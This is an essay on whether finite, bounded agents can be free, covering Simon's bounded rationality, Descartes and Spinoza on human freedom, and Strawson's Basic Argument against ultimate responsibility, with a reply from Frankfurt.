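# Can a finite mind be free? Bounded agents and the argument that freedom requires an unbounded one

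## What a bounded agent is, and what "free" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) defines "free will" as a significant kind of control over one's own actions. People have such control only within limits. They know little, think slowly, run out of time and did not choose the character that shapes their decisions. Some definitions of freedom seem to fit only a being without such limits, one that made itself, knows everything or depends on nothing outside it. No human being is free by those definitions. Whether that conclusion holds depends on which limits a mind has and on what "free" means.

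An agent is anything that selects among options based on what it believes and wants. A bounded agent has limited knowledge, computation, time, power or control over its own origin. An unbounded agent lacks one or more of these limits, so the word "unbounded" means little until someone specifies which ones.

### Five limits on one decision

Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, gets a job offer on Monday from a hospital in another city. She has until noon on Friday to accept. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon tried to describe how someone in her position can choose sensibly. He was criticizing the textbook idea of "economic man", who knows his options, foresees what each will bring and can compute which is best. In a 1953 draft with the same title, Simon used a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige as an example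 of values with no common denominator.

Ruth's first limit is knowledge. She cannot tell whether her future manager will stay, what rents will do, or how much she will like a city she has seen twice. In Simon's notation, *A* is the set of things she can do, *S* is the set of ways things could turn out, and *S*ₐ is the set of outcomes that might follow from option *a*. With complete information, each *S*ₐ has one member. At the other extreme, every option could lead to any outcome in *S*, and she might as well choose at random. Calling a former colleague who works there would shrink the sets a little but take an evening.

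Limits on computation differ from missing facts because they remain even when she has all the facts. With both pension schemes on her kitchen table, she still doesn't know the sum she would draw at sixty-seven until she does the arithmetic, even though it follows from the documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a purer example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π settles the digit, so the person lacks only the calculation. Savage added that doing it would be a waste if it cost more than the prize. The amount of computation needed can be enormous even in a game with fully known rules. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight on each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for positions that were clearly won, he reduced the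 number he had to examine to below 100.

Time is a separate limit from computation. Ruth must answer by noon on Friday, and thinking twice as fast would not make a third hospital post its better offer before next Tuesday. Simon's house-seller has the same problem, because he must accept or refuse each bid before he sees the next. He can decide beforehand that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first bid that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. It gets Ruth an answer by noon, but not necessarily the best one.

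Her power is limited too, since she cannot hold both posts or move the new hospital nearer to her mother. Simon included bodily limits here. An organism's top speed restricts what it can do, so part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin".

Finally, Ruth gives weight to prestige and dreads hot summers, and she chose neither trait. She could try to care less about prestige, but that effort would itself come from wants she already had. Simon did not examine this limit on origin, and listed preferences among the things a model of rational choice takes as given. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) likewise explains bounded rationality by two of the five limits, those on knowledge and computational capacity. Economic man, the standard unbounded agent of economics, has complete information, perfect foresight and all the calculating power he needs, but he is still bounded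 in origin because he never picked his tastes.

### Which options count

Simon also separated the options objectively open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. Ruth considers two, accepting and declining. She could also ask for another week, ask her present employer to match the salary, or offer to start part-time. Her decision space is the set of options she chooses among, under a given description of the situation. Two accurate descriptions can include different options, as Ruth's own description has two and the one just given has five.

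The boundary also moves. In the 1953 draft, Simon suggested that someone who finds no satisfactory option among those considered will look for more, and that the considered set narrows again when satisfactory options come easily. Whoever describes the choice also has to decide what Ruth controls and what she must take as fixed. Her husband's willingness to move could be treated as a fact about her surroundings, like the rents, or equally as something the two of them will settle on Thursday night. Simon noticed that model-builders make such decisions implicitly when they pick their constraints.

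### Three senses of freedom

At eleven on Friday Ruth signs. Someone who wonders whether she did so freely may have any of three things in mind.

Freedom as alternatives is being able to do more than one thing. Philosophers disagree about what "able" means. On a conditional reading, Ruth could have declined if she would have done so had she chosen to. On a categorical reading, she could have declined only if declining was possible with everything up to that moment, including her tastes and reasoning, exactly as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the readings with the case of Luke, an agoraphobic. If Luke chose to go outside, he would go outside, so he passes the conditional test. His phobia prevents him from making that choice, so he fails the categorical one. He seems plainly unable to go out, which counts against the conditional reading, at least in this simple form.

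Freedom as sourcehood is being the origin of one's own actions. The Stoic Chrysippus held a modest version, on which an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choice among the options as you perceive them, even if earlier causes determined that choice. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, had a stricter requirement. He thought that if another being determined a person's will, the deed belonged to that other being. A recent account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza is nearer to Chrysippus. They ask whether the process that produced the action, in Ruth's case ordinary deliberation, enables the agent to recognize reasons, and whether in some possible situation it would have led her to act differently because she had a sufficient reason to. If half the salary would have made her decline, she passes the second part of the test.

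Freedom as control is having outcomes depend on what one chooses. The dependence is counterfactual: an outcome depends on a choice if it would have differed had the choice differed. Ruth controls where she works in December if declining would have left her somewhere else. (Philosophers often use "control" more loosely, for whatever free will turns out to consist in. The narrow sense is the useful one for separating the cases.)

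A person can easily be free in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the new hospital gave the post to someone else on Wednesday and has not told Ruth. She can still sign or refuse to sign, and her choice comes from her own deliberation, but in December she will be in her old job either way. She has alternatives and sourcehood without control over where she works. Or suppose the post is still open, but somebody puts a drug in her tea that makes her crave prestige for a week. Where she works still depends on whether she signs, but somebody else caused the craving that leads her to sign.

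A case of sourcehood without alternatives is harder to construct and more contested. Fischer, following Harry Frankfurt, imagines that a surgeon named Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides on Clinton unprompted, and the device does nothing. Fischer concludes that Jones is responsible for his vote although he could not have decided otherwise. Critics argue that if the sign the device watches for settles what Jones will decide, then factors beyond his control settled it, and they see no reason to call him responsible. If the sign does not settle it, they argue, he could still have decided for Bush.

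Philosophers usually take up these disputes to settle a further one about praise and blame, and many define free will as whatever control moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) keeps free will and moral responsibility apart because someone could believe in either one without the other. Ruth's case is another reason to separate them, since we can ask whether she was free when she changed hospitals even though nobody praises or blames her for it.

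### The argument

The argument against the freedom of finite agents has this general form:

1. An agent is free only if it has some property P.
2. Only an unbounded agent has P.
3. So no finite agent is free.

The argument is valid if "finite" in the conclusion refers to the same limit that the unbounded agent lacks. If premise P is that freedom requires unlimited knowledge, the conclusion applies to agents with limited knowledge, but not to an agent that knows everything and has a weak body.

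Let P be self-creation. The reason for this choice is sourcehood. If Ruth acts from a character that others gave her, they seem to be the real origin of what she does. Perfect foresight would not help her, as the example of economic man shows. An opponent can deny the first premise and say, with Chrysippus or Fischer, that an action can be hers even if she did not make herself. An opponent can also say that nothing could make itself, not even a god. But then the second premise is only vacuously true, and any problem with freedom does not come from being finite.

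Another version of the argument holds that freedom requires complete knowledge. Someone who cannot tell what her signature will lead to seems to be gambling with the outcome, and so to have poor control over it. The debate about self-creation does not address this worry. The natural reply is that freedom requires only some knowledge. Aristotle, for example, held that an action is voluntary when its origin is in us and we are aware of its particular circumstances. Ruth knows that she is signing a contract, which post it is for and when it starts. A defender of the argument would have to explain why that is not enough.

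P may also be independence from everything external, which is close to Spinoza's definition of a free thing. Ruth lacks this independence, since she could not have accepted a job that nobody offered. A mind that knew every fact could still need other people's offers, and so could a being that had somehow made itself last year, so replies to the other two versions of P do not address this one. It is easy to switch versions mid-argument, for example by starting from Ruth's ignorance about rents and concluding that she is not the source of her own act.

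### Why determinism is a separate question

Most writing on free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* is similarly loose. In the standard precise version, a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, entails a complete description of it at any other time. *What is Determinism?* argues that philosophers were wrong to settle on entailment and that the definition should mention natural necessity. The loose definition is enough for the question of finitude.

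Compatibilism is the view that free action is possible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and their best-known argument is the Consequence Argument of Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. It holds that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, and that since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis replied that the argument depends on confusing two abilities. A person in a deterministic world may be able to do something such that, if she did it, a law of nature would have been broken, but this is a much weaker ability than being able to break a law.

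The premises of the Consequence Argument do not depend on how much an agent knows or how fast it thinks. They would apply equally to an ideal computer with endless memory, each of whose steps fixes the next, so an agent could be infinite in memory and still be fully determined. A finite agent could also be undetermined. Epicurus held that atoms sometimes swerve slightly from their usual paths, and many readers take him to have based human freedom on the swerve. If an atom swerved in Ruth's brain on Friday morning, her decision might no longer be determined, but she would know no more about rents, have no more time before noon, and still not have chosen her dread of hot summers. Determinism also does not settle what she can know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on incompatibilism, determinism leaves open whether finite beings could discover the laws, let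 alone predict everything with them.

The questions do overlap in libertarianism, the incompatibilist view that people have free will. Libertarians have traditionally held that free will requires a "godlike power to be an uncaused cause" of changes in the world, which sounds much like P as independence. But Robert Kane, also a libertarian, thinks a free action can have causes if they are indeterministic, and an agent can meet that condition without being unlimited.

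Impossibilism is the view that free will is impossible for "non-godlike creatures like us", whatever the laws of nature are like and whether or not they are deterministic. *Constructive Dilemma Arguments for the Impossibility of Free Will* describes one way to arrive at this view. Anyone who thinks free will is incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism seems committed to saying that nobody could have it. The argument about finite agents is another way to arrive at impossibilism, and it doesn't require a premise about determinism.

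### The nine cases

For each case, we ask which limits bind the agent, which sense of freedom they threaten, and whether removing them would help. Descartes and Spinoza come first because both measured human freedom against God's. The case of a person who would have to choose their own character isolates the limit on how far agents can be the source of what they are. An agent that knows in advance what it will decide has, if anything, too much knowledge. Someone in front of a locked safe is physically able to dial the right number but doesn't know it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computation, lets us ask what remains of the problem without that limit.

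In the later cases, something outside the agent has changed what the agent can do. A brain stimulator changes a patient's abilities and what he wants. A benevolent superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) looks after a person much better than she could look after herself. Two people can lift a table only together, and another person has arranged someone's choice. These last two cases raise the question that Ruth's husband raised on a small scale, whether other people belong inside an agent's decision space or among the facts that bound it.

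These cases were chosen because they separate the limits and the senses of freedom, which ordinary decisions seldom do. They are not a random sample, so we can infer little about how often people are free from how many of the nine agents are.

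## Descartes and Spinoza on the freedom of a finite mind

In the Fourth Meditation of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, in Jonathan Bennett's English version of 2004), René Descartes tries to explain why he makes so many mistakes, given his belief that a perfect God made him and would never deceive him. His answer depends on the claim that a finite human mind knows very little compared with God, but its will, taken strictly in itself, is just as great as God's.

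Baruch Spinoza, who published a textbook on Descartes's philosophy in 1663, came to think that Descartes was wrong about the will and freedom. In Spinoza's system, only God is completely free. But Spinoza also thought that people could become freer, and the last part of his *Ethics* (1677) is titled "Of the Power of the Understanding, or of Human Freedom".

### A will as great as God's

Descartes held that judging takes two faculties. A person has ideas with the intellect and accepts or rejects them with the will. He could easily conceive of a greater intellect, memory or imagination than his own, but he found that he couldn't conceive of a greater will.

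Descartes admitted that God's will is accompanied by far more knowledge and power than ours, and that God decides about far more things. But he thought these differences lie outside the will itself, which is only the ability to do or not do something, or to accept or reject it. He called the will a "single unitary thing" from which nobody could take a part away. The idea seems to be that an ability to say yes or no doesn't come in degrees. Ruth, the pharmacist with the job offer, can accept or refuse the contract, and a being that knew every rent in the new city would have only the same two options.

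Descartes denies that only an unbounded agent has an unlimited will, so he can accept that freedom requires one without concluding that finite minds are unfree. This doesn't give finite agents much control, though, because he sets aside the knowledge and power that make God's will effective.

Descartes gave two definitions of the will in quick succession, and they don't obviously match. The first is the ability to do or not do something, which is freedom as alternatives. In the second, which Bennett translates as a more accurate version, we are free when we accept or pursue something without any sense that an external force is pushing us. This is closer to freedom as sourcehood, and it allows Descartes to say that he can be free without being inclined both ways.

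Descartes thought that a strong inclination makes a choice more free, provided that it comes from clear knowledge or divine grace. His example is the discovery that he exists. Once he noticed that his asking whether anything exists showed that he did, he could not help believing it, though no outside force compelled him. He was strongly inclined to agree because he understood it so clearly. He called indifference, the state of having no reason to go one way rather than the other, the poorest kind of freedom because it shows only a lack of knowledge.

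For Descartes, the will does not vary in size, but choices can be more or less free, and the intellect's limits affect how free they are. He thought that removing those limits would make him freer. If he always saw what was true and good, he would never need to deliberate and would be "wholly free" (whether such a being has any alternatives is a question for the case of an agent that foresees its own decision). He also thought that God could have given him a clear understanding of everything he would ever think about without taking away any of his freedom.

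Descartes counts himself as most free when he could not help agreeing. Anyone who thinks freedom requires alternatives in the categorical sense will find this hard to accept. His second definition permits it, but it is difficult to see how the first does.

### How the will leads to error

Descartes concluded that he makes mistakes because his will has a wider scope than his intellect, so he can form opinions on matters he doesn't understand. At this stage of the *Meditations*, for instance, he knows that he is a thinking thing and has an idea of bodily things, but he has found no convincing reason to say that the two are the same or that they differ. Picking an answer anyway would be a misuse of his will, even if the answer were right, because he would have reached the truth by chance.

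Descartes's remedy for error is to suspend judgment until the matter is clear. He admitted that he couldn't keep his attention fixed on this rule, but he thought repeated meditation would make it a habit. A limited intellect therefore doesn't force anyone into error, because people can leave a question open instead of answering it too early.

The rule is harder to follow with a deadline like Ruth's. She can suspend judgment about whether she will like the new city, but she can't put off answering the hospital, because saying nothing by noon on Friday amounts to declining. Descartes counted people as indifferent whenever their knowledge isn't clear enough at the time of decision, so her decision to sign would rank somewhere near the bottom of his scale of freedom, along with most of the important choices people make. This seems to be a problem with tying the grade of freedom so closely to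 clarity, although he could reply that a low grade of freedom is still freedom.

### Willing what we have no idea of

Pierre Gassendi, whose objections appeared with the *Meditations*, complained that the will never aims at anything the intellect has not already perceived. Spinoza argued for much the same point at greater length in the *Ethics*, in a note (scholium) to proposition 49 of Part II.

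Spinoza first stated the Cartesian argument for thinking the will infinite and the intellect finite. To assent to infinitely many things that we don't now perceive, we would need a greater power of understanding, but no greater power of assenting than we already have. Spinoza agreed that the will extends further than the intellect if "intellect" covers only clear and distinct ideas, but he denied that it extends further than perception in general. If we cannot perceive something at all, we cannot think about it, and so we cannot will anything about it. We can affirm one thing after another without end, but we can also perceive one body after another without end, and nobody calls the senses infinite for that reason.

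Descartes could accept all of this. When he wondered whether mind and body were the same, he had ideas of both and lacked only clear understanding, so his account of error needs only what Spinoza grants. He had also already conceded that God's will extends to more objects than his own, but the claim he cared about concerned the will in itself.

Spinoza answers Descartes's claim that the will is unlimited by denying that there is a will apart from particular acts of affirming and denying. "The will" is a general word for what those acts have in common, just as "stone-ness" is a general word for what stones have in common. The will looks limitless because a general idea covers any number of instances. The same reasoning would apply to the idea of being. To understand infinitely many more beings, we would need a greater intellect but not a more universal idea of being, and this hardly shows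 that we have an infinite faculty.

Spinoza went further and denied that affirming an idea is a separate act from having it. He argued that nobody first has the idea of a triangle and then decides to affirm that its angles equal two right angles, because the affirmation is part of the idea. A child who imagines a winged horse and perceives nothing else will treat the horse as present, because the child has no idea that excludes its existence. In Spinoza's view, an adult who suspends judgment about the horse is only perceiving that her idea of it is inadequate, which requires no special power.

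Some of what Descartes reports about himself fits Spinoza's account fairly well. When he saw clearly that he existed, he couldn't help agreeing, and when he found his old beliefs open to some doubt, that alone made him suppose them false. In both cases his judgment followed what he perceived. The cases that still suggest a separate will are those in which someone sees that a belief is only a guess and keeps it anyway. Descartes would say that she is misusing her will, while Spinoza has to say that she doesn't fully see that it is a guess, or that some other idea keeps the belief in place. It isn't clear how either could convince the other.

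Descartes's defenders can also cite the case of a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, midway between food and drink. A separate will would let him pick one. Spinoza replied that if the man perceives nothing else, he will die there, and that he didn't know whether to call such a man an ass. Real people nearly always perceive something else, which may be why Spinoza's answer sounds implausible.

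### Why only God is a free cause

Even if Spinoza is right about judgment, a mind without a separate will might be free in some other way. His argument that no human being is completely free has a different basis. He wrote the *Ethics* in the manner of a geometry book, with definitions and numbered propositions, and the steps are far apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza* and Hadley Cooney (2020), in *A Model of Human Nature We May Look to*, both trace the connections. The argument runs as follows:

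1. A thing is free if it exists from the necessity of its own nature alone and nothing but itself determines it to act (Part I, definition 7).
2. Only God fits this description (Part I, proposition 17, second corollary).
3. Another finite thing determines every finite thing to exist and to act, and the same is true of that other thing, and so on to infinity (Part I, proposition 28).
4. A human being is always part of nature, and always undergoes some changes that his or her own nature cannot explain (Part IV, proposition 4).
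5. So no human being is free in the sense of definition 7.

The second step depends on Spinoza's conception of God as the whole of nature, rather than a person who makes plans. God is the only substance, meaning the only thing that depends on nothing else. Spinoza argued that two substances cannot share an attribute (a basic nature, such as thought or extension in space). God has all the attributes, so none remain for a second substance. Minds, chairs and plants are "modes", or ways in which the one substance exists. Since nothing is outside God, nothing could compel God to do anything.

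Spinoza thought that the chain in the third step couldn't end in God, because whatever follows directly from God's infinite nature must itself be infinite and eternal. The immediate cause of a finite thing therefore has to be another finite thing. This applies to thoughts as well as bodies, and in Part II of his *Ethics* Spinoza concludes that the mind has no free will, because each act of willing has a cause that itself has a cause, without end.

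The first and third steps are enough for the conclusion, but the fourth shows that a finite mind would fail definition 7 even if Spinoza weakened it. The definition sets two conditions, one on where a thing came from and one on how it acts. Descartes had admitted that he failed the first. He argued in the Third Meditation that if he had made himself, he would have given himself every perfection he could think of, and he would be God. He did not conclude that he was unfree (Galen Strawson's regress argument, about choosing one's own character, puts much more weight on origins). Suppose that Spinoza dropped the first condition and required only that a person, once alive, act from her own nature alone. Proposition 4 rules out even that, because there are always outside things stronger than she is. Spinoza held that a thing can perish only through external causes, so a person who met the second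 condition completely could never die.

The limits that matter for Spinoza are therefore those on origin and power. Determinism has an odd role in his account, because his God is as determined as anything else. Everything follows from God's nature as necessarily as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of a triangle. In a letter of 1674, which Cooney quotes, Spinoza wrote that he placed freedom "not in a free decree, but in a free necessity". An atomic swerve of the kind Epicurus imagined would not bring a human being closer to meeting Spinoza's definition of freedom.

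If we accept Spinoza's definition of freedom and his picture of nature, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a finite mind cannot be free. The definition is easier to question. It starts from a plausible contrast between acting and being made to act, but then requires that nothing else contribute to what you do or to your existence. Only the whole of nature could meet that standard. Spinoza evidently didn't think it was the only useful one, since he spent much of the rest of the *Ethics* explaining how people become free.

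### Freedom by degrees

In Part III of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defined an adequate cause as one through which we can clearly and distinctly understand its effect, and a partial cause as one that explains only some of the effect. He said that we act when something happens of which we are the adequate cause, and that outside things act on us when we are only a partial cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that people are freer the more they act in this sense and less free the more they suffer from passions.

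Spinoza connects adequate causes with adequate ideas. An adequate idea is complete and has all the marks of a true idea even before anyone compares it with its object. If an action follows from such an idea, the person's own mind is enough to explain it. An inadequate idea is partial or confused, and to explain what follows from it we have to mention something outside the mind. Most ideas from the senses are inadequate because they mix up the nature of the outside thing with that of the perceiver's body.

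Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Pieter, leave their village by the same road at the same hour because the river is rising. Pieter heard shouting, pictured himself drowning and ran. A full explanation of why he ran has to include the shouting, his uncle's story about an earlier flood, and the state of his nerves that evening. He would have run just as fast from a false alarm, and he might have stayed if a confident friend had laughed at him. Spinoza includes the timid person's flight among the acts that people mistakenly think they choose freely, because they know what they want but not what makes them want it.

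Anna understands that her house stands on low ground and that water collects there. She wants to go on living, and she sees that leaving will help her do so and that piling furniture against the door will not. Spinoza thought that everything strives to continue existing and that this striving is its essence. Anna's leaving follows largely from that striving and from her understanding of what serves it. In a passage that Cooney reproduces, Spinoza says that a free man's timely flight shows as much strength of mind as fighting would.

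Despite their difference, Anna and Pieter do the same thing and have the same underlying desire. Spinoza held that the same appetite can lead a person to act or leave him controlled by outside causes, so whatever someone does from passion he could also do from reason. Pieter can become freer by understanding his fear, since Spinoza thought that a passion stops being a passion once we form a clear and distinct idea of it. This doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes. Anna's decision had causes too, and given everything that came before it, she could not have stayed behind. She is freer than Pieter in the sense of sourcehood.

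She doesn't have it completely. The river is not part of her nature, and she learned it was rising by looking through a window, so part of the explanation for her leaving lies outside her. A person either is or is not the adequate cause of a given effect, and freedom seems to come in degrees for Spinoza because a life, or even a single evening, contains many effects. This is why he so often writes that people act "insofar as" they have adequate ideas.

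Knowledge is not always enough, either. Spinoza accepted that people who see the better course often take the worse one. In Part IV he argued that only a stronger and opposite emotion can restrain an emotion, and that a true idea does so only if it also affects us as an emotion does. Anna may understand the flood well and still freeze on the stairs. More understanding would tend to make her freer, but her power would still be limited.

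This reply changes the first premise of the argument about finite agents. Spinoza can say that an agent is free to the extent that it is independent, rather than only if it is completely independent. A finite agent is then less free than God but can still be free. The reply does require finite agents to have some independence. If no human being ever had an adequate idea, humans would have no freedom on this account.

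### Adequate ideas and infinite histories

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Della Rocca has raised this worry. One of Spinoza's axioms is that knowledge of an effect depends on and involves knowledge of its cause. Every finite thing has a finite cause, which has another, and so on to infinity. To know any finite thing adequately, we would apparently have to know its whole infinite causal history. Anna would need to understand the rain that filled the river, the weather that brought the rain, and everything before that. No finite mind could do this. The objection uses only Spinoza's own premises, including the proposition that implied finite things are unfree.

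Eugene Marshall answers that some objects of knowledge have no such history. Besides finite modes, Spinoza recognised infinite modes, such as motion and rest, which many commentators identify with the most general laws of nature. These follow from God's nature without an infinite series of finite causes in between. Spinoza also thought that all things share certain properties, which are present equally in the part and in the whole, and that any idea we have of these properties must be adequate. He called such ideas common notions and treated them as the foundation of reasoning. If common notions concern the infinite modes, as some commentators believe, then a finite mind can have adequate ideas without tracing an infinite series of causes.

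Intuitive knowledge, which Spinoza considered the highest kind and which is supposed to reach the essences of particular things, raises a further difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Marshall addresses it by distinguishing two ways of considering a thing. Knowing a thing as it exists at a certain time would require knowing its causal history, but knowing its essence as something eternal, contained in God's attributes, would not.

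Marshall's answer is probably enough to preserve some human freedom, but it seems to create a difficulty for most ordinary action. Anna can have an adequate idea of how bodies move in general, but she also needs to know that this river is rising now, and she learns that particular fact from her senses. An act that depends on such a belief can't follow from adequate ideas alone. Perhaps the general part of her reasoning is fully her own and the rest isn't. If so, she is freer than Pieter, who fled with very little reasoning, but she is still not the whole adequate cause of her leaving the village, and it is hard to think of any practical decision of which she would be.

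### Whether anyone could be the free man

Near the end of Part IV of the *Ethics*, Spinoza describes the "free man", who lives by reason alone. He thinks about death less than about anything else, shows as much strength of mind in avoiding dangers as in overcoming them, is grateful to other free men and never acts deceitfully. Spinoza offers him as a model of human nature, but commentators disagree about whether a human being could match it.

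Cooney reports that most of them think not, then argues the opposite. Daniel Garber reasons that someone who lives by reason alone has only adequate ideas, so he can affect outside things but they can't affect him. Charles Jarrett remarks that only God fits this description, and that the ideal for a human being is then to be God. Jonathan Bennett's objection is about perception. The free man has to learn about his circumstances to look after his interests intelligently, but he can't use his senses if his freedom consists in being self-caused. This is a stronger form of Anna's difficulty with the window.

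Cooney argues that these readings apply the wrong definition of freedom to the free man. Spinoza never cites definition 7 in the propositions about the free man, and she concludes that the *Ethics* contains two notions of freedom, one for God and one for people. A free man in the human sense acts on adequate ideas and doesn't let inadequate ones determine what he does. It doesn't follow that he has no inadequate ideas. She also points out that Spinoza's free man is finite and sociable. He runs away when he should, declines favours from ignorant people "as far as he can" but accepts their help when he needs it, and is freer in a state than alone. Spinoza even asks whether he should use treachery to save himself from death (the answer is no), a question that would make little sense if nothing could kill him.

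Some of the text counts against Cooney's reading. In the demonstration of proposition 68, Spinoza says that a man who was born free and remained free would have only adequate ideas, and in the note that follows he calls this hypothesis false because of proposition 4. Someone who thinks the free man is attainable can reply that Spinoza rules out only being born free, and that a person might still become free later. But the demonstration appears to explain what freedom is, in the terms that Garber uses. Garber's reading therefore makes better sense of this proof, although Cooney's better explains the free man's behaviour.

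The dispute matters to Spinoza's ethics because people are supposed to guide their lives by the model. Sanem Soyarslan, who thinks the free man is out of reach, gives the guiding role instead to the wise man, who still has passions but bears them calmly. Cooney replies that Spinoza never separates the free man from the wise man and contrasts both with the same ignorant man. A model may also be able to guide people who will never match it. Don Garrett compares complete freedom to a limit that finite beings can approach without attaining, and Spinoza defined the good as what we know will bring us "nearer and nearer" to the model. On that reading, Pieter could become as free as Anna, and Anna could become freer than she is, although neither would ever be free of outside causes.

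## A person who would have to choose their own character

Spinoza thought that someone like Pieter could become freer by understanding his fear. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson agrees that people can change themselves. But he argues that this could never make them ultimately responsible for what they are like, because every such change starts from a character they already had.

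Judith, a fifty-year-old dentist, learns at her aunt's funeral that her aunt had paid a neighbour's heating bills for eleven years. Judith earns far more than her aunt did, and she can't remember when she last gave anybody anything apart from birthday presents. She decides to become more generous. She starts giving away a tenth of her income and lending her car to people who ask, and by spring she does both without having to talk herself into it.

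Judith's generosity seems to be her own work in a way that her height is not. But her cousin heard the same story at the same table and thought only that their aunt had let people take advantage of her. The story shamed Judith because she already considered meanness a fault, and her resolution lasted through the winter because she is stubborn. Perhaps she had worked on those traits years before, but then she would have had some reason to do so, and that reason would also have come from somewhere.

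### The Basic Argument

Strawson calls his argument the Basic Argument. In its shortest form, nothing can be the cause of itself, and a truly responsible person would have to be the cause of herself in certain crucial mental respects, so nobody is truly responsible. His longer version has ten steps. Applied to Judith and slightly condensed, they are:

1. When Judith acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
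2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could not have made such a choice without already having some principles of choice, P₁, such as values, preferences or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also be truly responsible for P₁, and so must have chosen P₁.
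6. That choice required earlier principles, P₂, which she must also have chosen, and so on.
7. True self-determination would therefore require her to complete an infinite series of choices of principles of choice, which is impossible.
8. So she is not truly responsible for anything she does.

By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. Understanding the idea doesn't require believing in hell. According to Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson later described it less dramatically, saying that people are truly responsible if punishing or rewarding them could be fair without doing any practical good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* calls this basic desert. Strawson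 concludes that, in this ultimate sense, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair.

Chance can't make Judith responsible, since she would be no more responsible for a random event in her brain than for her genes. Strawson argues that a self separate from her character, which considered her inclinations and then decided, wouldn't make her responsible either. That self would decide as it does because of the way it is, so the same argument would apply to it.

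Some philosophers have accepted the demand that people choose their own character and concluded that people meet it. Kant, whom Strawson quotes, held that a man must have made himself good or evil by free choice, since otherwise nobody could hold him responsible for being either.

### Whether an unbounded agent would escape

The actual Judith fails because her series of choices has a beginning. At some point in childhood she had preferences that came from her genes and her parents, and all her later efforts to change herself stemmed from those preferences.

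Suppose instead that Judith had always existed, and had chosen each set of principles in light of an earlier set. Let Rₙ mean that she is truly responsible for Pₙ. According to the argument, R₁ then holds only if R₂ does, R₂ only if R₃ does, and so on forever. These conditions are all satisfied if she is responsible for every set of principles, but also if she is responsible for none. The reason for denying that the actual Judith is responsible therefore doesn't apply to an everlasting Judith, but this doesn't show that the everlasting Judith is responsible. Hartman similarly points out that the conditions are only necessary ones. On Strawson's view, responsibility has to originate somewhere in the series, and it can't do so in a series with no first choice.

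The everlasting Judith might also have been generous throughout or mean throughout, and no choice she made settled which history she would have. She made each choice with the earlier part of her history already in place, which counts against the argument that she chose the whole history by choosing every part of it.

Unlimited speed does not solve the problem either. Imagine an agent that makes infinitely many choices in a minute, spending half a minute on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on. It makes its first choice on principles it did not choose. If it works in the opposite order, so that each choice takes twice as long as the one before, there is no first choice, just as with an infinite past. If it makes all the choices at the same instant, each still depends on principles that another choice supplies.

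In a note, Strawson says that the series would need both a beginning and an end, which is impossible. But an infinite series can have both, as the fractions from 0 to 1 do if we include 0 and 1. The problem is that the first choice would have to rest on principles the agent could not have chosen.

Susan Wolf, quoted in *Self made* (Cushing 2017), writes that "literal self-creation is not just empirically, but logically, impossible". Hartman explains the contradiction: an agent's act of creating itself is supposed to make it responsible for what it is, but by Strawson's rule it can be responsible for that act only if it is already responsible for what it is.

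A time machine doesn't remove the problem. In *The Ultimate Source*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a woman called Jane who travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and directs her own childhood up to the moment she leaves. Jane controls her whole past, but her past has already influenced her when she does so, and she didn't choose for this loop to exist rather than another. Spinoza's self-caused God isn't contradictory in this way, because it exists by the necessity of its own nature. But it never chose that nature, so it doesn't satisfy step 3 either.

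So an infinite past, unlimited speed and self-causation all fail to provide ultimate responsibility. Hartman quotes a later passage in which Strawson accepts that not even God could determine his own motives in the required way. Being finite is therefore not what keeps Judith from being ultimately responsible.

### Owning a character without having made it

Most replies to the argument reject the idea that Judith can be responsible for acting on her character only if she made it. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) disagrees with Aristotle, who thought that we are responsible for our characters because we partly caused them. Frankfurt thinks people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them. They do this when they identify with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes.

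Frankfurt's theory depends on a hierarchy of desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Judith wants to lend her neighbour the car and also wants to keep it clean, and she wants the generous desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt called this kind of desire a second-order volition, and he called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". Judith's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt's own example is someone who wants to act from warmth and generosity and does so.

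This account faces a regress of its own. Judith might find that she wants to be generous mainly because she wants people at her aunt's church to admire her, and she might dislike that motive. She would then need a third-order desire to settle the matter, and perhaps a fourth. Frankfurt first said that a "decisive commitment" ends the regress. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this was an arbitrary refusal to consider higher-order desires.

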